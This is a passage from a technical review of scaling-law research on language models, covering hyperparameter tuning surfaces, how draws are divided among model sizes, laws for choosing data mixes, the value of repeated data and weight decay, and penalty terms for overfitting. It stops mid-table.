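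*AutoML Loss Landscapes* (Pushak and Hoos, 2022) examined whole surfaces on coarser grids and found them fairly benign. It covered eight machine-learning tasks, four of which used small neural networks with nine settings. A surface passed the test for a single valley if, after allowing for measurement error, every grid point could be reached from the best configuration by moving between neighbouring points without the loss ever falling. Of the seven surfaces with usable error estimates, only two failed, and in those two only 3 and 41 of the 62,208 configurations were out of reach.

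A surface can have one valley without being a quadratic bowl. None of the eight surfaces was convex, and 39 to 50 percent of points on the neural networks' surfaces violated convexity. On these surfaces, Pushak and Hoos attribute 17 to 29 percent of the variation in loss to interactions among six settings at once, and less than 5 percent to settings acting alone. γ can be low despite such strong interactions because it describes only the region around the best configuration, while their analysis includes the worst configurations on the grid.

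They also tried tuning one setting at a time, which should fail when settings interact. Starting from the worst configuration, they chose the best value of each setting once, in random order. This could reach a result statistically tied with the best on all eight surfaces, and for pairs of settings it succeeded in 81 percent of cases. However, "tied" means only that the confidence intervals overlap, and fitting a scaling law requires distinguishing much smaller differences in loss.

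Four years earlier, Pushak and Hoos had reached a similar conclusion in *Algorithm Configuration Landscapes* about programs for logic, planning and route-finding problems. They varied one setting at a time, and 192 of the 193 resulting curves were consistent with a single convex valley. Only 18 of the curves were clearly not flat, however, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds.

### How much tuning a scaling law needs

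Lourie and colleagues ran their 2026 search on seven sizes of language model, each twice as large as the last, from 4 million to 268 million parameters. The search covered the seven settings whose ranges appear in the first section. They trained between 826 and 934 configurations at each of the four smallest sizes, 128 at each of the next two and 64 at the largest. They fitted scaling laws to the four smallest sizes and tested the predictions on the three larger ones.

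To see how much tuning such a law requires, they repeated the fit using the best of 4, 16, 64 or 256 random draws at each size. With 4 draws no law was visible, and with 16 the poor configurations still added too much noise for a reliable estimate. With 64 the law was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Training all 256 draws at each of the four sizes takes a third as much compute as training one 1-billion-parameter model on the same number of tokens per parameter.

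The share of good settings helps explain the result. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of draws finished within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss. (Bits per character is the loss in base-2 logarithms divided by the number of characters.) Four draws therefore have a 28 percent chance of including one that good, and 64 draws have a 99.5 percent chance. Even a result within 0.1 is much too imprecise for a law whose predictions are accurate to about 0.004.

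The number 256 applies to a search with almost no prior knowledge, in which the highest learning rate is 10,000 times the lowest. Hoffmann and colleagues got useful laws from one carefully chosen recipe at each size, because much of the searching had been done in earlier work. A developer who starts with good ranges should need fewer draws.

Lourie and colleagues conclude that tuning matters more than any other factor. Choosing the best configuration separately for each combination of model size and data, instead of one run per size, halved the mean squared error on the largest models. Lowering the learning rate at the end of training cut the mean squared error by 98 percent, which makes the typical error about seven times smaller. They describe these as refinements because the law was recognisable without them. But the comparison started from a full search, so it shows that the law can be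 recognisable without learning-rate decay when everything else is well tuned, but not how much decay would matter after a modest search.

### Does the parameter count matter?

Lourie and colleagues counted parameters in six ways, which differed in whether they included the embedding table, the last layer and the computation for attention, and got a reasonable scaling law from each. In Porian and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, counting the last layer closed more than a third of the gap between Kaplan and colleagues' exponent and the exponent found after tuning.

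The conflict mostly disappears because the two teams measured different things. Lourie and colleagues judged each law by how well it predicted the loss, while Porian and colleagues looked at how it divided compute between model size and data. The dimensions of the 2026 models show how the counting method can change the division of compute but hardly affect the loss prediction. The last layer makes up 93 percent of the smallest model's count and 19 percent of the largest's. The four sizes used for fitting span a factor of about 9 when the last layer and attention are included, and about 108 when they are not.

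A law can fit the same losses over either range of N, but the exponent for N is roughly half as large over the longer range. If both exponents were 0.35 with the fuller count, the best model size would grow as compute to the power 0.50. Halving the exponent for N raises that power to about 0.67. The method of counting therefore matters to a developer choosing a model size, even though it matters little for forecasting the loss.

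### Are larger models easier to tune?

The share of draws within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss rose from 7.9 percent at 4 million parameters to 28.1 percent at 134 million. By this measure, four draws on the larger model are as likely to find a good configuration as sixteen on the smaller one. The big change came from increasing model size and data together, since increasing only one had a small effect. Lourie and colleagues suggest this is why so many methods for transferring settings to large models work reasonably well. If the loss changes little near the optimum, a method can miss the best settings without raising the loss much.

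The band of 0.1 is absolute, though, and losses bunch together as models improve, so more draws would fall inside it even if relative sensitivity did not change. Relative sensitivity stays the same if every configuration's excess loss shrinks by the same factor, so that one 20 percent above the best stays 20 percent above it. Between 4 and 134 million parameters, model size and data both grow 32-fold. With exponents of about 0.35, as in Besiroglu and colleagues' refit, the excess loss falls by a factor of 3.4. If γ is 2, the share of draws inside the band then rises by the same factor, from 7.9 to about 27 percent, which is almost the whole measured increase. If γ is 1, the share rises only to about 14 percent.

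An absolute band also understates how sensitive larger models are to hyperparameters when sensitivity is measured in compute. When the excess loss is small, making up a 0.1 increase in loss takes a larger proportional increase in compute.

The search ranges may also have made small models look harder to tune. The largest batch size in the range is about 4.2 million tokens. The smallest model trains on 134 million tokens before decay, so it gets only 32 steps at that batch size, while a model with 134 million parameters gets 1,024. Three of the seven batch sizes gave the smallest model 128 steps or fewer, so many of its draws were unlikely to do well regardless of their other hyperparameters. Kaplan and colleagues' large batches had put small models at the same disadvantage. If the search had set a range for the number of steps instead of the batch size, the difference between model sizes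 might have been smaller.

The effective number of hyperparameters avoids the problem with the absolute band, because rescaling all the excess losses leaves γ unchanged. Lourie and colleagues estimated it for each model size at eight training lengths. It fell towards 1 as the models grew, with or without learning-rate decay, and the amount of data affected it much less. They find it odd that γ depends on scale when it was the same across architectures in the 2025 experiments, and they warn that the trend could differ under another parameterisation such as μP.

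The fitting procedure weakens this result because it does not allow γ to be less than 1. An estimate of exactly 1 may therefore be the best fit or only the lowest value allowed. The limit makes sense if the surface is quadratic, since at least one direction has to matter. But a flatter valley, such as one where the loss rises with the fourth power of distance, would look like a γ of 0.5. If large models had such valleys, the limit would hide the evidence against a quadratic surface.

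The thresholds were also chosen by eye, and they differed greatly between sizes. At the end of training, the fit used the best 8 percent of draws for the smallest model and the best 50 percent for the two largest. A wider threshold can lower γ by itself. For example, if the loss is ½(x² + 0.01z²), with x and z each ranging from −1 to 1, then γ is 2 within 0.005 of the best loss, because both settings limit which draws qualify. In a wider band, every value of z qualifies, and the share of good draws grows as if γ were 1. Part of the decline could therefore come from measuring γ over a wider region in larger models. However, the quadratic shape fitted a wider region in those models, which is itself a sign of a simpler surface.

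For large models, the procedure also had to estimate four constants from only 32 runs, half of the 64 draws. The fitted σ presumably reflects small, irregular effects of the settings themselves. It cannot come directly from differences between seeds, because the 2026 searches used fixed seeds.

Wang and colleagues' fit gives some independent but weaker support for falling sensitivity. Its surface also flattens slightly with scale, although they varied only the learning rate and batch size. The trend also depends on architecture, since sensitivity fell only slightly with an older placement of the normalisation layers. The largest model in the 2026 search had 268 million parameters, about 1/260 of Chinchilla's size. It would be risky to assume from this small-scale trend that a model of Chinchilla's size tolerates errors in its settings.

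### Attempts to model the surface at every size

If the surface is simple at each size and changes smoothly between sizes, one formula should be able to describe all of it. Lourie and colleagues tried to combine the usual scaling law with a quadratic in the hyperparameters x:

L(N, D, x) ≈ E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)(1 + q(x))

Here q(x) is the proportional increase in excess loss caused by settings that are less than ideal. With any reasonable settings, the loss then approaches E as model size and data grow. They fitted several versions to the small models, allowing at most three effective hyperparameters in most of them, and tested the predictions at 268 million parameters:

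| What the model assumes | Typical error, bits per character |
|---|---|
| Only model size and data matter | 0.141 |
| The quadratic is the same at every size | 0.100 |
| The best settings shift with scale | 0.081 |
| The curvature changes with scale | 0.104 |
| Both change with scale | 0.101 |
| A neural network learns the effect of the settings | 0.124 |

Including the hyperparameters always helped, but the best version was still about 18 times less accurate than the scaling law for the best configurations. The ranking also changed with details such as the starting point of the fit. Lourie and colleagues report no consistent success and recommend tuning each size separately.

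Letting the curvature change with scale made the predictions slightly worse than keeping it fixed. With fixed curvature, the formula gives poor settings the same proportional penalty at every size, but a smaller absolute penalty at larger sizes. The result is therefore consistent with much of the measured fall in sensitivity coming from the shrinking excess loss, though the evidence is weak because the fits were so unstable.

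### Dividing runs among sizes

Lourie and colleagues also derived a rule for how many draws to make at each size when the aim is to predict the loss of a larger model. It combines the speed of random search with the weights that each measured loss receives in the forecast. If size j gets M_j draws, the expected tuning error there is A_j M_j^(−2/γ_j), where A_j = (b_j − a_j)Γ(1 + 2/γ_j). Multiplying by the size of that point's weight in the forecast, |h_j|, and adding over the sizes gives an upper bound on the effect of tuning errors:

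Σ |h_j| A_j M_j^(−2/γ_j)

The total compute is Σ M_j c_j, where c_j is the compute for one run. The bound is lowest when a little more compute would reduce it equally at every size. Solving for the number of draws gives

M_j = (2|h_j|A_j/(γ_j λ c_j))^(γ_j/(γ_j + 2))

The constant λ sets the overall scale, and the developer adjusts it until the runs use up the budget. A size gets more draws if its loss has a large effect on the forecast and fewer if its runs take a lot of compute.

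Take the sizes 4, 8, 17 and 34 million and a forecast for 67 million. If data grows with model size, the runs take 1, 4, 16 and 64 units of compute. The weights for a straight-line fit are again −½, 0, ½ and 1. Suppose that γ is 2 for the two smaller sizes and 1 for the two larger, and that b − a is the same throughout. With 935 units of compute, the rule gives:

| Model size | Draws | Share of compute |
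|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 89 | 10% |
| 8 million | 1 | 0.4% |
| 17 million | 13 | 22% |
| 34 million | 10 | 68% |

The smallest model gets most of the draws, since each takes little compute there. Most of the compute still goes to the largest model, which has the strongest influence on the forecast. The second size has a weight of zero, so the rule would give it no draws, but the table includes one to anchor the fit. Spending the same compute on 11 draws at every size would more than double the bound.

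The rule requires knowing γ before the search, and estimating γ takes many runs. It also ignores seed noise and assumes the irreducible loss is known. If that loss is unknown, the fit is not a straight line and the weights change. With a single draw at the second size, a developer would be unlikely to notice that the straight line was wrong. Lourie and colleagues have not yet tested the rule experimentally.

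## Experiments on the data mix

The searches described so far kept the training text fixed while other settings varied. Developers also have to choose the text, usually a mix of sources such as web pages, books and computer code. In a scaling law, D counts tokens regardless of their source, so a law fitted to runs on one mix holds only for that mix.

### How the mix enters the law

Write h for the mix, a list of shares h₁, h₂ and so on that add up to 1. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, start from the general form

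L(N, D, h) = E(h) + A(h)/N^α(h) + B(h)/D^β(h)

All five constants can depend on the mix. They also depend on the test text, because the same model has different losses on code and novels, so each test set needs its own law. E(h) includes the unpredictability of the test text and any extra loss that arises because the training mix fits the model's predictions to a different kind of text. This extra loss would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data.

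The formula for the best split between model size and data does not contain E. If the mix affects only E, every mix has the same best split, and the best mix is the same at every N and D. If the mix affects A or B, the best model size changes by a constant factor. If it affects the exponents, that factor can grow with compute. Shukor and colleagues found little evidence that the mix affects the exponents. Letting the exponents vary with the mix changed the average prediction error from 1.30 to 1.21 percent for language models and from 0.58 to 0.60 percent for models of images and text.

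DeepSeek reported a larger effect. According to Porian and colleagues, its sweep on OpenWebText2 gave an exponent of 0.578 for the best model size, higher than on its main data set. DeepSeek attributed the difference to OpenWebText2's higher quality, which would mean that more of any extra compute should go to model size when the data is better. Porian and colleagues got 0.518 on the same data set. If compute increases a thousandfold, the best model grows 54-fold with the first exponent and 36-fold with the second.

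Porian and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's runs repeated data, since OpenWebText2 has only about 30 billion tokens. If repeated tokens help less than new ones, larger runs gain less from more data and do better with bigger models, which raises the model-size exponent. Nobody has settled the question, so DeepSeek's result is weak evidence that data quality itself changes the best split between model size and data.

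### A curve through a few mixes

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, looked for a formula that predicts the loss of untried mixes. They first trained models of 70 and 160 million parameters on five mixes of code from GitHub and web pages. With model size and training length fixed, the loss on each source followed an exponential curve in that source's share:

Lᵢ = cᵢ + kᵢ exp(tᵢhᵢ)

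Here cᵢ is the loss that no change of mix can remove, and tᵢ is negative, so a larger share lowers the loss. An invented example shows how to use the formula. Suppose three small models train on different mixes of code and web text, with these results:

| Share of code | Loss on code | Loss on web text | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.378 | 2.889 | 2.134 |
| 50% | 1.179 | 2.947 | 2.063 |
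| 75% | 1.084 | 3.043 | 2.063 |

Three evenly spaced points are enough to solve for the three constants. The loss on code falls by 0.199 in the first step and by 0.094 in the second (from unrounded values). The ratio is 0.47, which is exp(−3 × 0.25), so t is −3 for code. The same calculation gives −2 for web text. Solving for the other constants gives, with h as the share of code,

L_code = 1.0 + 0.8 exp(−3h)

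L_web = 2.8 + 0.4 exp(−2(1 − h))

If both losses matter equally, the best mix is where a little more code lowers one loss as fast as it raises the other. Setting 3 × 0.8 exp(−3h) equal to 2 × 0.4 exp(−2(1 − h)) and taking logarithms gives

h* = (2 + ln(2.4/0.8))/5 = 0.62

The predicted mean loss at 62 percent code is 2.056, which is 0.007 lower than the best of the three runs. By Besiroglu and colleagues' scaling law, lowering the loss by that much at Gopher's scale would take about a fifth more compute.

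With more than two sources, Ye and colleagues add up the effects inside the exponential:

Lᵢ = cᵢ + kᵢ exp(Σⱼ tᵢⱼhⱼ)

The constant tᵢⱼ describes how text from source j affects the loss on source i. For five broad parts of the Pile, most effects between different sources were close to zero, but dialogue lowered the loss on internet text, and code and mathematics raised it on prose. In a test with three sources, the law fitted to 24 mixes predicted the losses for eight others with an average error of 0.037 for GitHub and less than 0.01 for books and web pages.

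To reach a larger scale, they chained three fits. They trained models of 70 to 410 million parameters on 20 mixes for 30 billion tokens each. For each mix, they extrapolated the loss first to a longer run and then to a larger model. They then fitted the mixing law to the extrapolated losses. The target was a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens of RedPajama, a public collection of text. With the predicted mix, the model reached the default mix's final loss after 73 percent of the steps. They estimate that the default mix would have needed 48 percent more steps to match the predicted mix's final loss.

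### Ranking mixes with tiny models

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) assume in *RegMix* that if one data mix beats another in small models, it also beats it in large ones. They call this rank invariance. Under this assumption, a developer needs only the order of the mixes and doesn't have to predict the large model's loss.

Liu and colleagues chose a data mix by random search followed by regression. They drew 512 random mixes of 17 sources from the Pile and trained a model with 1 million parameters on each, for 1 billion tokens. They then fitted an ensemble of decision trees to predict the loss on web pages from each source's share of the mix. The ensemble can score a million untried mixes in under ten seconds. They averaged the 100 mixes with the lowest predicted loss and used the result to train the large model.

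To test the assumption, they trained 64 models with 1 billion parameters on other random mixes, for 25 billion tokens each. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.88 for a linear regression. As with other random searches, the number of models mattered more than the length of each run. Training 512 models on 0.2 billion tokens each gave better predictions than training 128 models on 0.8 billion each.

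However, RegMix gained little over the simple rule of training on web pages alone. Its model averaged 47.3 percent on 14 benchmarks, compared with 46.8 for the web-only model and 45.1 for the Pile's original mix. The correlation also covers a wide range of mixes, so it mainly shows that poor mixes stay poor. It is weaker evidence for the order of the few best ones.

### Putting size, data and mix in one formula

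Shukor and colleagues fitted two laws that contain N, D and the mix together. In the additive law, the mix has a term of its own:

L = E + 1/(Σ Kᵢhᵢ^pᵢ) + A/N^α + B/D^β

Kᵢ and pᵢ are constants to fit for each source. Because N and D do not appear in the mix's term, the best mix is the same at every scale. The joint law keeps that term but also makes A and B depend on the mix, so the best mix can change with scale.

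They fitted both laws to language models with 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters, trained on up to 60 mixes of seven sources, and tested them on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The joint law fitted the small runs better on every source. On the large models its average error was slightly lower, 1.30 percent compared with 1.39, but the additive law was more accurate on five of the seven sources. The joint law's lower average came mostly from Wikipedia, where its error was 2.09 percent compared with 4.45 for the additive law. These errors are large compared with the differences between good mixes, although an error that is the same for every mix would not change which mix is chosen.

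Most of these runs used a constant learning rate, but the best shares for four sources hardly changed with a cosine schedule. They were 35, 18, 30 and 17 percent with the cosine schedule and 34, 17, 32 and 17 percent with the constant rate.

Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, offer a theory of why the best mix should shift. They assume that all sources share basic skills such as grammar, while each also has its own rare skills. These rare skills compete for the model's limited capacity, and training favours those that most reduce the loss on the training mix. If this competition were the only factor, the best training mix would match the mix that the developer cares about, because training would then minimise the loss on that mix.

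In practice the best mix often differs from the target mix. Dai and Zheng explain this with a second term, Aᵢ/(Dhᵢ)^aᵢ, for the error left when a model has seen too few examples from source i. Sources that are harder to learn should therefore make up a larger share of the training data than of the target mix. The term shrinks as D grows, so for a model of fixed size the formula implies that the best mix moves towards the target mix in longer runs.

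They fitted their law to some of the 64 large RegMix models and predicted the losses of the others with an average error of 1.53 percent, compared with 2.21 percent for the additive law and 6.99 percent for the exponential law. This version of the additive law was at a disadvantage because it has 595 constants for 17 sources, while theirs has 85, and there were at most 1,088 measured losses to fit.

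Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, also start from competition for capacity. They divide text into hidden types, which need not match the named sources, and write sᵢ for the share of type i that a mix produces:

L = E + Σ Kᵢ/(sᵢ^aᵢ N^bᵢ)

The best mix depends on model size only if the bᵢ differ, because otherwise N factors out. The measurements suggest that some types of text benefit more from size than others. Moving from a small model to a large one lowered the loss on knowledge text 4.3 times as much as moving from small to medium, compared with 2.4 times for mathematics. So in the fitted law, the best share of knowledge text rises with model size, while the shares of mathematics and code fall.

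They also compared ways of dividing the fitting runs among model sizes. The most accurate division put most runs at the smallest and largest sizes and few in between. The rule that Lourie and colleagues derived for random search gives a similar pattern.

### Does the best small-scale mix stay best?

In the invented example, the best share of code for a larger model depends on how each loss shrinks. If the larger model divides both 0.8 and 0.4 by the same factor, the best share stays at 62 percent. If it halves the 0.8 for code but doesn't change the 0.4 for web text, the best share drops to 48 percent, and keeping it at 62 percent would raise the mean loss by about 0.007.

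In several experiments, mixes carried over well to larger models. In *RegMix*, they did so across a thousandfold increase in model size. *Olmix* (2026) reports that rankings of mixes from small models agree strongly with those from 1-billion-parameter models, provided the small models have more than about 15 million parameters. In *MergeMix* (2026), a mix for a late stage of training, chosen using an 8-billion-parameter model, beat a manually tuned mix at 16 billion parameters, though this was only a doubling in size. For models of images and text with up to 8 billion parameters, Shukor and colleagues found that the additive law's single mix did about as well as the joint law's size-specific mixes.

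Other experiments found that adjusting for scale helps. Dai and Zheng fitted their law at 200 million parameters and used it to choose a mix for 700 million, which did better than the mix that was best at the smaller size. Li, Gu and Zhang made the largest jump. They fitted their law to mixture-of-experts models that use at most 150 million parameters per token, then trained a model with 55 billion parameters that uses 1.2 billion per token. These were the average benchmark scores:

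| How the mix was chosen | Score |
|---|---|
| Search over hand-designed mixes on the full-size model | 0.496 |
| Best mix for a small model, copied | 0.514 |
| Ye and colleagues' law | 0.519 |
| Shukor and colleagues' law | 0.526 |
| Li, Gu and Zhang's law | 0.532 |

Copying the small model's mix gave half of the total gain over the hand-designed mix, and adjusting it for scale gave the other half. The ranking of the last two laws is less certain because Shukor and colleagues' law did better on both mathematics benchmarks.

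The clearest failures happen when a good source is small. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) mixed web pages with WikiText, which has 117 million tokens, and measured the loss on WikiText. If half of a 10-billion-token run comes from WikiText, the model trains on all of WikiText 43 times. In a trial run one-sixteenth as long with the same mix, it does so fewer than three times, so the harm from heavy repetition doesn't show up.

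For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, the best share of web pages in the short trial differed by 0.85 from the best share in the full run. The best mix must therefore have been at least 85 percent WikiText in the trial and at most 15 percent in the full run. Zhou and colleagues then shrank the sources along with the run, so that the trial repeated WikiText as often as the full run would. This reduced the error to 0.10, but for a model with 30 million parameters it raised the error from 0.25 to 0.55. For the larger model, extrapolating a line through two ordinary trials gave an error of 0.09 and used 19 percent of the full run's tokens.

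The same problem affects filtering, in which developers discard lower-quality data. In 2024 Goyal and colleagues studied it in CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, and argued that the right filter depends on compute. Suppose a filter keeps the best 10 percent of a trillion tokens. A run of 100 billion tokens would use each one once, but a run of 2 trillion would use each one 20 times. Repeated data loses its value, so fresh data of lower quality eventually becomes more useful. A filter that works best in small runs can therefore be too strict for a large one. Ye and colleagues cite this work as a reason not to copy mixes directly from small models.

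Other training settings can also interfere with these experiments. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) compares this problem to poor hyperparameter transfer. It notes that μP might help if small and large models trained for the same number of steps, but small trials are usually much shorter. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that existing methods often set the constants in their mixing laws inaccurately, which explained the methods' inconsistent results. The method it proposes re-estimates the constants and adjusts the mix during training.

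Small runs are good for ruling out poor mixes and usually find a good one. They are less reliable for setting the exact share of each source, and can be badly wrong when the large run would exhaust a source that the small run barely used.

### Equal loss on different data

All these methods choose a mix by its loss, but developers care about what the model can do. For most other settings, loss is a safe substitute for capability. Lourie and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with the same pretraining loss have similar capabilities if their pretraining data is the same, even when they differ in size, hyperparameters, architecture or tokeniser. Lourie and colleagues saw the same pattern in two versions of the transformer, whose accuracy on several benchmarks followed a single curve when plotted against loss. A developer comparing learning rates can therefore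 pick the one with the lower loss without running benchmarks, even if individual benchmark scores are hard to forecast.

This link no longer holds when the data changes. In the invented example, the mixes with 50 and 75 percent code have the same mean loss of 2.063, but the model trained on 50 percent code is better at web text and the one trained on 75 percent is better at code. Whether either is preferable depends on how much weight the developer gives each source, which cannot be determined from the losses.

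Shukor and colleagues trained one of their largest models, with 7 billion parameters, on the mix with the lowest predicted average loss over its seven sources, and another on the mix with the lowest predicted loss on OpenHermes, a small, high-quality data set used to fine-tune models. On MMLU, the first answered 32 percent of questions correctly and the second 37 percent, while the collection's standard mix gave 25 percent, no better than guessing. The choice of test text thus mattered about as much as optimising the mix. In Liu and colleagues' 64 large models, loss on ordinary web pages was the best guide to benchmark results, not loss on Wikipedia as they had expected.

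Li, Gu and Zhang try to restore the link between loss and benchmark scores by predicting each score from many losses at once. They fit a logistic curve to losses on more than 200 validation sets, and it predicts scores on 14 benchmarks with low error. Collecting data for the fit takes little extra compute, because every saved checkpoint of a run provides another set of losses and scores. But the fit comes from mixes of five known sources, and a new kind of data could change the relationship again. Lourie and colleagues therefore limit their case for small-scale experiments to research on models, and leave research on data as an open problem.

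### The search moves to smaller models

Mixing laws still need a search, with many models trained on different mixes. By the 6ND rule, the fitting runs took this much compute:

| Method | Fitting runs (FLOPs) | One target run (FLOPs) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegMix | 3.1 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 0.02 |
| Shukor and colleagues | 2.5 × 10²² | 6.3 × 10²¹ | 4 |
| Ye and colleagues | 3.7 × 10²¹ | 6.0 × 10²⁰ | 6 |

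For the two methods that predict the loss itself, fitting the law took several times as much compute as training the model it was meant to improve. Both were demonstrations on small target models, and the same runs would be a much smaller share of the compute for a larger one. Ye and colleagues' fitting runs would take 0.6 percent of the compute used for Gopher, although the law would then have to extrapolate much further. Shukor and colleagues found afterwards that 10 to 20 mixes were enough, far fewer than they had used at most model sizes.

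*Olmix* recommends at least 3(m + 1) small runs for m sources, or 24 for seven, so the recommended minimum grows linearly with the number of sources. A grid over seven sources, with five values for each of the six free shares, would have 15,625 points before removing those whose shares add up to more than 1. The fitted laws therefore replace most of the search over shares, and the runs that remain use small models. The developer still has to decide how to divide the text into sources and which test text represents the abilities the model should have.

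## Experiments on regularisation and repeated data

Regularisation keeps a network from overfitting, or memorising its training data at the expense of its predictions on new text. Hoffmann and colleagues' law has no term for overfitting and hardly needed one. *No Train No Gain* (2023) notes that developers typically trained even the largest models for no more than one pass through the data, or epoch. In a single pass, the model predicts each batch before it trains on it, so even the training loss measures performance on new text.

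Single-pass training requires a growing supply of text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by 3 percent a year, while the compute used for pretraining quadruples. Once the text runs out, a developer has to repeat it, and a scaling law in N and D no longer has enough variables because it doesn't distinguish a token's tenth appearance from its first.

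### The value of another pass

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 passes. They assumed that each repetition is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. Adding up the passes gives, approximately, an effective amount of data

D′ = U + UR*(1 − e^(−R/R*))

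where U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of repetitions, one less than the number of passes. D′ then replaces D in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. A fit to 182 runs gave R* = 15.4. The table applies the formula to 10 billion unique tokens:

| | 4 passes | 40 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed | 40 billion | 400 billion |
| Effective tokens, D′ | 37 billion | 152 billion |
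| Value compared with the same amount of fresh text | 93% | 38% |
| Value of the last pass compared with a fresh one | 85% | 8% |
| Added loss compared with fresh text | 0.007 | 0.049 |

The last row is for a model with at most 500 million parameters. However many passes the model makes, D′ stays below 164 billion.

Direct comparisons support the result for four passes. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens had a loss 0.5 percent higher than one trained for a single pass over 178 billion. Models with 2.8 billion parameters, all trained on the same total number of tokens, averaged 20.9 on a set of benchmarks after one pass, 20.6 after four passes and 14.1 after 44 passes.

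The figure for forty passes is much less certain than the figure for four. Muennighoff and colleagues also fitted the sum of the passes directly, without the approximation in the formula above, and explained slightly more of the variation in loss (81 percent instead of 78). With the constants from this fit, forty passes are worth 33 fresh ones instead of 15, while four are worth 3.9 instead of 3.7.

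The formula also discounts parameters beyond the best number for a single pass over the unique data. The constant is 5.3 for these excess parameters and 15.4 for repeated tokens, so the excess parameters lose value faster. Muennighoff and colleagues therefore recommend using most additional compute for more passes instead of a larger model. In a test with 25 billion unique tokens, a model with 27 percent fewer parameters and more passes reached a lower loss than one that followed Hoffmann and colleagues' law.

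In this formula, extra passes over the data and extra parameters can stop lowering the loss but can't raise it, although in the experiments too many of either eventually did. Muennighoff and colleagues left most of the runs where this happened out of the fit, arguing that a developer can stop early or use a smaller model. They also suspected that better regularisation would prevent the increase, but they kept most hyperparameters fixed, including the peak learning rate, which was 0.0002 for every model.

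### Thirty times the usual weight decay

Kim and colleagues tested that suspicion on 200 million tokens of web text. They began with the usual weight decay of 0.1 and tuned the learning rate and number of passes for each model size. The best model, with 600 million parameters, reached a loss of 3.75, and one with 1.4 billion did worse. They then tuned weight decay as well:

| | 150 million | 300 million | 600 million | 1.4 billion |
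|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Passes | 16 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Weight decay | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

For the two largest models, the best weight decay was 32 times the usual value. The loss now fell with every increase in size, and the four results fitted

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

with N in billions. By this formula, the 1.4-billion-parameter model reaches about 3.47, which is 0.28 below the best result with default weight decay. A developer who had only the default runs would have concluded that models above 600 million parameters were useless on this data. The default recipe has a tuning gap that grows with model size.

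The same problem may affect Muennighoff and colleagues' advice to favour more passes through the data over more parameters. For 200 million unique tokens, their formula counts parameters above about 10 million as excess. It predicts that increasing parameters from 150 million to 1.4 billion lowers the loss by about 0.02, whereas Kim and colleagues' fit predicts a drop of about 0.3. The two teams used different text, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large difference. The constant of 5.3 probably reflects poor regularisation as well as a real limit on what large models can learn from little data.

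The value of repeating data also depends on the training settings. Muennighoff and colleagues got the lowest loss with 59 passes when they trained a 146-million-parameter model on 100 million tokens. Kim and colleagues trained a model of nearly the same size on twice the data, with a learning rate 15 times higher, and it did best with 16 passes. Muennighoff and colleagues had predicted that a higher learning rate would make the returns from extra passes diminish sooner.

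Copying the settings from the smallest model did not work. When Kim and colleagues used its weight decay of 0.8 at every size, the loss no longer fell steadily as models grew. When they used its 16 passes over the data, the improvement levelled off early. They had to search separately at each size, starting from a good guess and moving to a neighbouring setting whenever it gave a lower loss. With three hyperparameters, confirming that a setting beats all its neighbours takes six more runs. They also could not judge runs early, because strong weight decay slowed progress at first and helped only near the end.

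Kim and colleagues lowered the loss further with ensembles, in which several models trained with different random seeds make a joint prediction from their averaged scores. Three models with 300 million parameters each did better than 3.43, the limit for a single model of any size. These are the estimated limits for each method:

| Method | Estimated lowest loss |
|---|---|
| One model, tuned weight decay, unlimited size | 3.43 |
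| Unlimited ensemble of 300-million-parameter models, single-model settings | 3.34 |
| The same ensemble, with settings tuned for it | 3.27 |
| Unlimited ensemble of models of unlimited size | 3.17 |

The best ensemble members were trained with half the weight decay of the best single model and twice as many passes over the data. Each member overfits more, but averaging their outputs cancels some of the errors. The best regularisation therefore depends on whether the developer will use the model alone or in an ensemble.

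Kim and colleagues estimate that the default recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to reach a loss of 3.17. That figure relies on several extrapolations, each from a handful of points. The default recipe would need 3.75 times as much data to match the largest ensemble they trained, which had five models with 1.4 billion parameters each. The 1.4-billion-parameter model also had fewer layers than the 600-million-parameter one, which may have contributed to its poor result with default weight decay. The improvement persisted up to 1.6 billion tokens, which is still a tiny data set for a large language model.

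### Laws with a penalty for overfitting

Several papers from 2026 add the harm from overfitting to the scaling law itself. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, distinguish the number of unique examples, D, from the total number the model processes, T:

L = E + (L₀ − E)h/(1 + h), with h = a/N^α + b/T^β + cN^γ/D^δ

L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. The three terms of h represent a model that is too small, training that is too short, and overfitting. When h is small and data is plentiful, the formula behaves like Hoffmann and colleagues' law.

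With unlimited training, the middle term vanishes. Setting the derivative of the other two to zero gives a best model size for a fixed data set:

N* = (αaD^δ/(γc))^(1/(α + γ))

In Bryant and Liu's experiments on recognising handwritten digits, the best network for 60,000 images had about 250,000 parameters. Larger networks did worse however long they trained.

They also refitted the formula to five published sets of language-model runs, including one by Gadre and colleagues with up to 640 tokens per parameter. In each set they held out the tenth of the runs that used the most compute. The table gives the typical prediction error on those runs, with a sixth set that Bryant and Liu trained themselves on simple children's stories:

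| Runs | Hoffmann and colleagues' formula | Muennighoff and colleagues' formula | Bryant and Liu's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 2.3% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
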